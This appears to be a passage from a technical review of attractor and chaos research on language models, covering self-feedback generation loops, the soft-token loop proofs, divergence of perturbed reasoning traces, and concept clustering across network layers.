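If the same instruction appears at every step, the outputs may resemble one another even when none of them affects the next. Kaplanski tested this by generating every step from the starting text, without feedback. Recurrence was higher without feedback than with it for continuation (0.90 versus 0.29) and paraphrase (0.94 versus 0.88). Only summarizing and negating gave more similar outputs with feedback (0.92) than without it (0.71).

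The result for continuation isn't surprising, because repeated answers to one prompt are naturally similar, while a continuing story has to change. But similarity within a loop isn't by itself evidence that feedback produced an attractor, because for two of these three loops, the fixed starting text and instruction alone produced outputs at least as similar as the loop's.

Prompts can also create apparent attractors when there is no loop. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3, an open model, the 1,000 longest conversations from a public dataset and ended each with the same request, which began "Deeply feel into which part of you which is most alive right now". He then computed embeddings of the answers and reduced them to 50 dimensions. Several clustering methods gave five clusters, which he tentatively describes as attractors.

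One commenter argued that much of the clustering came from the request itself, and suggested trying a very different one, such as asking the model to describe its current processing state, to see whether the same clusters appeared. If they didn't, the map would show how conversations interact with one question about feelings, not the model's own states. Bricknell welcomed the suggestion. Another commenter proposed putting ordinary text before the request to see whether the answers would form different clusters.

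The conversations also affected the map. About a fifth were close to pornographic, and Bricknell attributes a cluster of "sensual" answers to them. Another cluster consisted of answers in languages other than English. A simple classifier could predict the cluster from the conversation moderately well, with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bricknell sees this as a possible way to screen prompts, but we would expect the same result if the answers simply followed the conversations.

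The agreement between clustering methods is weaker support than it seems, because they all used the same reduced embeddings. UMAP, which produced these embeddings, is designed to keep similar points together and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Each conversation also contributed only one answer, so the experiment could not show whether a state lasts or whether the model returns to it. Bricknell lists the state's effect on the next turn as a question for later work.

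### What a convincing test needs

A researcher who suspects that a model's conversations with itself are drawn to long farewells should decide in advance what counts as a farewell, and check the embedding or classifier against people's readings of a sample of the transcripts. The conversations should start from different subjects and use several wordings of the instructions. For comparison, the model should also answer each opening prompt many times in separate contexts, without seeing its earlier replies. This would show how much of the pattern comes from the prompts.

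The researcher can then interrupt settled conversations with text on another subject. Each interrupted conversation needs two uninterrupted copies, one for comparison and one for measuring the stochastic floor under the same conditions. Varying the length of the interruption and whether it stays in the context afterwards would help. If conversations return to the settled state only when the interrupting text has been deleted and the old farewells are still there, the remaining transcript may be causing the return. In a replace loop, the model should receive the interrupting text without that text becoming the next state.

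Runs should continue until the share of runs that have returned stops changing, and the analysis should give similar results with a different embedding and a different way of grouping the texts. Kaplanski did many of these checks, but almost entirely on one model. A repeat with gpt-4.1-nano, a smaller OpenAI model, reproduced the broad differences between loops but did not remeasure the floor or the 40-token threshold.

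A study also needs many runs when the floor is high. If undisturbed twins differ 35 percent of the time, it needs about 370 runs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 45 percent. With 50 runs in each group, it would have the same chance only if the rate rose to about 62 percent.

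## In which versions of the system have attractors been computed or proved?

Researchers need stochastic floors, clusters and embeddings because nobody can calculate where ordinary generated text will settle, but they can calculate this for some simplified versions of the system. The most complete results come from the soft-token loop that Jones studied, which removes both the random choice of a token and the growing context.

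### A loop without tokens

In this loop, the model reads a fixed prompt and a single vector x. The probability-weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, which Jones calls the soft token, then replaces x:

x → F(x) = Eᵀ · softmax(z(x)/T)

Here z(x) is the list of logits, T is the temperature, and E is the table of token vectors, which has 151,936 rows in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. If the probabilities are 60 percent for "it" and 40 percent for "there", the soft token lies between their two vectors, slightly closer to the one for "it". Soft Thinking also feeds similar averages back into a model as it reasons, but with a growing context.

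The derivative of F plays the same role as the slope of the logistic map. It tells us whether a small difference between two states grows or shrinks in one step:

DF(x) = (1/T) · Σ · J

- J measures how much the network's final hidden state changes when its input changes.
- Σ is the covariance of the token vectors under the current probabilities. It is large when several tokens with different vectors compete, and close to zero when one token has almost all the probability.
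- 1/T reflects that probabilities respond more sharply to the logits at low temperature.

Suppose there are only two tokens, represented by the numbers 0 and 1, with J = 3 and T = 0.5. Σ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the second token. At p = 0.5, the derivative is 1.5, so a small difference grows by half. At p = 0.99, the derivative is 0.06, so a small difference shrinks to about 6% of its size.

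This form applies to models that use the same vectors for input and output. Jones proves that the loop in these models could not cycle if the network passed its input through unchanged, so every cycle depends on what the network does to the soft token. Jones also proves that at a high enough temperature the loop has one fixed point, which attracts every starting state. But for the smallest model the proof applies only at temperatures of at least 2,700, while in four long scans without steering, chaos appeared only between about 0.6 and 1.9.

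### Repeating text and chaos

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which nearby states separate. If two states start a tiny distance δ(0) apart, their distance after n steps is approximately

δ(n) ≈ δ(0) · exp(λn)

If the exponent λ is 0.3, a difference of one millionth grows to about 1 in 46 steps. If the exponent is negative, the difference shrinks. One attracting 8-cycle in the soft-token loop has an exponent of −0.56, so each trip around the cycle reduces a small deviation to about 1 percent of its size. Jones calls a run chaotic if its exponent is positive and its states show no repeating period.

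Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a steering vector, the difference between the model's average hidden states for philosophical and for neutral sentences. In the region examined most closely, about 65 percent of the settings led to repeating text and 30 percent to chaos. When Jones ran a sample of the chaotic settings for 100,000 steps, about three quarters stayed chaotic.

Chaos appeared without steering in eleven of fourteen models that use all their weights at each step. Random steering vectors produced at least as much chaos as the philosophical vector. With steering, chaos also appeared in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and, in a narrow range of settings, in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

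The loop can have more than one attractor at the same settings. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the most probable tokens spelled "The existence" paragraph after paragraph from one starting state, and "is it is it" from another. Only the starting state differed, so the two states lie in different basins of attraction in the strict sense.

### How cycles double and disappear

The logistic map shows one route from a cycle to chaos. As its parameter r increases, a 2-cycle replaces the fixed point at r = 3, a 4-cycle replaces the 2-cycle at 3.449, and further doublings follow at 3.544 and 3.5644. The first interval between doublings is 4.75 times as long as the second, and the second is 4.66 times as long as the third. In a large class of maps, including this one, the ratio of successive intervals approaches Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.6692.

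As Jones changed the steering strength, the period of the "The existence" loop doubled in the same way, from 3 to 6 to 12 and eventually to 1,536 steps. The early ratios between successive doubling intervals were irregular (14.9 and 3.1), but the last was 4.6688, close to the Feigenbaum constant of about 4.6692. This agreement suggests that the loop behaves almost like a map of a single number here, although its state has 896, because differences in all the other directions shrink too quickly to matter.

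An attracting cycle can also vanish by merging with an unstable one. Just past that point, the loop still slows down where the cycle used to be. If u is the position along the slow direction, measured once per trip around the old cycle, and ε is how far the settings are past the merger, then

u → u + aε + bu²

When a and b have the same sign, u never stops moving, but moves very slowly while u and ε are small. Jones calculated a and b from the network's derivatives. For the "is it" cycle, the formula predicted that crossing the slow region would take 71 trips at ε = 0.00001 and 14 at ε = 0.0001, and it took exactly that many.

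Jones then made predictions for four other mergers before running the tests. A continuous version of the formula was correct to within one trip in 42 of 48 cases, where a trip is 2, 6 or 8 steps of the loop. In the other six, the crossing was 3 to 5 percent shorter than predicted. Jones had set a stricter standard in advance, which required every main prediction to be within one trip, and neither round of tests met it.

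When Jones let the loop run freely at ε = 0.00001, each slow crossing kept it near the vanished cycle for 40 to 70 trips, or 80 to 140 steps of almost periodic motion. The run had no randomness, and no attracting cycle remained there. This matters for experiments on text because it shows that even almost perfect repetition in a noise-free run can be temporary.

### What the proofs establish

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so a simulation can't prove that a cycle exists. Jones instead used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges that are certain to contain the true values, and proved that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct has an attracting 8-cycle. Jones also proved that at another setting the model has both an attracting 2-cycle and an attracting 3-cycle, which write "is it" and "The existence" respectively. The proofs cover the network with all its layers and its whole vocabulary.

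The proved basins are extremely small. The 2-cycle attracts every state within about 10⁻²⁰⁵ of one of its points, and the 3-cycle attracts every state within about 10⁻²¹¹. Simulations that start much further away also reach the cycles, but Jones has not proved which cycle an ordinary starting state reaches. The evidence for chaos also comes from finite-length simulations.

Rounding errors can be used to test whether a loop returns to its attractor after a small disturbance. Jones ran the same loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly changes the rounding. The two runs stayed together in 182 of 192 periodic loops and separated in 190 of 192 chaotic ones. When Jones moved the state by a billionth or more, over 10 percent of the periodic loops separated, presumably because they crossed into another basin of attraction.

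The two kinds of loop can't always be told apart from the text alone. In 65 of 182 chaotic runs along one line of settings, the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 recorded steps. In the clearest case, the same seven tokens kept recurring, but the probability of the last one varied irregularly between 23.5 and 25.4 percent. A researcher who saw only the text would have called this a cycle. Exactly repeating tokens are therefore weaker evidence of a cycle than an exactly repeating state, because the state determines what happens next.

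### How little carries over to ordinary text

Several of the results support Jones's warning that ordinary sampled generation is a different system. As the temperature approaches zero, the soft-token loop becomes greedy decoding with a one-token memory. But "is it" was not a cycle of that greedy loop at any steering strength Jones tested. The cycle exists because the soft token blends "it" with "there", and "is" with "'s", which a loop that picks one token at each step can't do.

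Sampling also shortened the slow crossings. At the smallest distance tested, they lasted an average of 120 steps when Jones averaged over all tokens, but only about 8 steps when Jones averaged eight sampled tokens. They became rare with a single sampled token per step. A longer memory made chaos more common. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at about a third of the tested temperatures when its memory held only the last soft token, and at more than four fifths when it held the last 8 or 16.

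Jones also checked whether chaos in the soft-token loop predicts anything about ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on multiplication problems whose prompts produced a chaotic loop, but the gap disappeared after Jones adjusted for problem difficulty.

The soft-token loop also can't explain repetition loops in ordinary text, because its window holds only one soft token and so contains no earlier copies of a phrase to make another repetition more likely.

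Jones also modeled a conversation between two copies of a model by linking two soft-token loops, giving each copy a mixture of its own soft token and the other's. If c is the other copy's share of the mixture, a small difference between the copies should shrink on average when c is between ½(1 − exp(−λ)) and ½. For a loop with λ = 0.098, the lower threshold is 0.046, and the copies began to match at a share between 0.045 and 0.05. The other two loops often needed a larger share than predicted. Below the threshold, many pairs settled into a joint cycle in which the copies wrote different texts. Neither copy has a transcript, so these results do little to explain why real conversations end in farewells or spiritual bliss.

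### Reasoning traces that part at one token

*Chaos in reason* looks for chaos in a setting much closer to normal use. The researchers had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, generate chains of thought with greedy decoding. They made a tiny random change to the vectors that represent the prompt, ran the model again and compared the hidden states of the two runs.

In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs started with the same tokens. During that stretch, the runs differed only in their hidden states, and the difference sometimes shrank, giving a negative exponent. Then one token differed, and the runs separated almost at once.

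A Lyapunov exponent doesn't describe such a jump well. Suppose the distance stays at 0.0001 for 200 tokens and then rises to 0.3 over the next five. The estimated exponent is 0.04 if we use all 205 tokens and 1.6 if we use only the last five. The researchers found that exponential curves generally fit poorly and concluded that they could not reliably estimate an overall exponent, so they measured how many tokens the runs produced before they first differed.

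Another experiment shows how the change reaches later tokens by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very small windows, they separated almost immediately. With medium-sized windows, they again never separated, because identical tokens filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt before it could change a token. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs eventually separated. A small disturbance can therefore be harmless if it leaves the context before it changes a token, but it never leaves in an append loop that keeps everything.

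In greedy decoding, the time to the first difference measures how easily a small change can flip a token choice. It doesn't measure this in sampled text, because two runs separate even if their prompts are identical. If two independent samples agree on the next token 90 percent of the time, the runs share only nine tokens on average before they differ. A researcher could measure sensitivity in sampled text by giving both runs the same random numbers, so that only the disturbance differs. Farid lists the exponent for token-by-token generation as not yet measured.

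Two states can move apart while both stay on the same chaotic attractor, so separation is also not evidence against an attractor. At one chaotic setting of the soft-token loop, runs from 498 of 512 starting states approached the same set of states, and nearby states within that set kept separating. The other 14 runs reached a repeating cycle of four states.

*Chaos in reason* tests sensitivity to small changes, and a claim about an attractor would still need a test of convergence. The paper treats separation together with bounded motion as a sign of chaos, but it also says the hidden states stay bounded because the network rescales them at every layer. Bounded motion therefore doesn't show that traces from different prompts approach a common set of states.

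### Do tokens gather as they pass through the layers?

Some researchers look for attractors inside the network, where each layer is a step. The state consists of the hidden states of all the tokens in the context, and each layer adds something to it:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

The rule f_l is different at every step because each layer has its own weights.

The theory simplifies the network by applying the same attention rule repeatedly and leaving out the other components. Each token is a point on a sphere and moves towards an average of all the tokens, in which closer tokens count more. As Farid summarizes, Geshkovski and colleagues proved that the tokens gather into clusters for a broad range of weights, and in the simplest cases into a single point. Several clusters can also be metastable, meaning that they last for an extremely long time before they merge.

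The simplest example has two tokens on a circle that pull on each other with equal weight. The angle D between them changes at the rate −sin D. If they start 90 degrees apart, the angle is about 40 degrees after one unit of time and about 6 degrees after three.

Farid tested whether this happens in the twelve-layer GPT-2. To measure alignment, Farid scaled each token's hidden state to length 1, averaged them, and took the length of the average. Alignment is 1 if all the hidden states point the same way and close to 0 if their directions cancel out. With random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 through the layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it was already 0.81 at the first layer and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

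The untrained network behaved most like the theory. The trained model's high alignment doesn't show attraction, because the tokens were about equally aligned at the start. It may only mean that all the hidden states share a large component that depends little on the text. Farid suggests that the learned weights and other parts of the model work against the clustering but has not tested this. If the tokens merged completely, the model would lose the differences between them and would not be useful.

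### Concept attractors

The hidden states of different prompts might still converge if the prompts are about the same subject. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, mainly examined Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They gave it 28 prompts about Harry Potter, *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia and Star Wars that shared few words. At layer 24, the hidden states formed four groups, one for each fictional world. The hidden states for programming languages formed groups at layer 19, and those for natural languages did so at layer 27.

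Chytas and Singh propose that the layers pull related prompts towards an attractor for their shared concept. In practice, what they call an attractor is usually the average hidden state of the prompts at a chosen layer. Computing this average does not show that anything pulls the prompts towards it, because any set of points has an average.

To support the idea, they approximate the layers by a single rule applied repeatedly:

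V → MV + t

V is the hidden state, and the fitting procedure sets the matrix M, the vector t and the number of repetitions so that the result matches the real hidden states at the chosen layer. If V were a single number, with M = 0.5 and t = 1, the rule would be V → 0.5V + 1, whose fixed point is 2. The procedure only allows values of M that shrink distances, so every rule it can produce has an attracting fixed point. A good fit therefore shows that a rule of this kind can reproduce the groups, but not that the layers contain the attractor.

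Other measurements suggest that the layers don't shrink all differences. Farid found that in Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers, training made each layer stretch some differences more. Before training, a difference along a layer's most sensitive direction grew on average about twice as much as the hidden state itself, and by the end of training it grew about ten times as much. In *Chaos in reason*, a small disturbance grew over the first few layers, levelled off and shrank only near the last layer.

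These findings don't rule out concept attractors, because a layer can stretch some differences while shrinking others. For example, the layers might shrink the differences in wording between two questions about Narnia but preserve the difference between Narnia and Star Wars. But we would expect this from any network that recognizes subjects.

The averages can be used to change a model's output. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 reduced a toxicity score from 72 to 38 in Llama 2 7B. Adding the average for a programming language made Llama 3.1 translate code into that language without instructions. These experiments deliberately move the hidden state, as steering does, but don't test whether it would return to the concept's region after a disturbance.

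### What "attractor" can mean over a few dozen layers

A small number of steps can be enough for states to converge, depending on how much each layer shrinks the distance between them. If each layer halved the distance between two states, 24 layers would reduce it by a factor of almost 17 million, but if each layer shrank it by only 5 percent, 29 percent would remain. The larger problem is that the rule changes at every layer. The region where the Narnia prompts gather at layer 24 need not attract anything at layer 25, and the later layers have to turn the state into a prediction of the next token.

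Farid argues that attractors and Lyapunov exponents need finite-time versions here. For concepts, this could mean that states from different prompts move closer together, relative to their size, between two specified layers, and that a disturbance added at the first layer mostly fades by the second. One direct test would be to disturb the states from the Narnia prompts at layer 10 and measure how much of the change remains at layer 24.

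The original definition of an attractor fits better when a network repeats the same layers. Recurrent-depth models such as Huginn apply one block of layers repeatedly until the hidden state settles, so a state can be a fixed point of the block. Jones found that Huginn's hidden state sometimes converged and sometimes became unstable and oscillated, but found no chaos.
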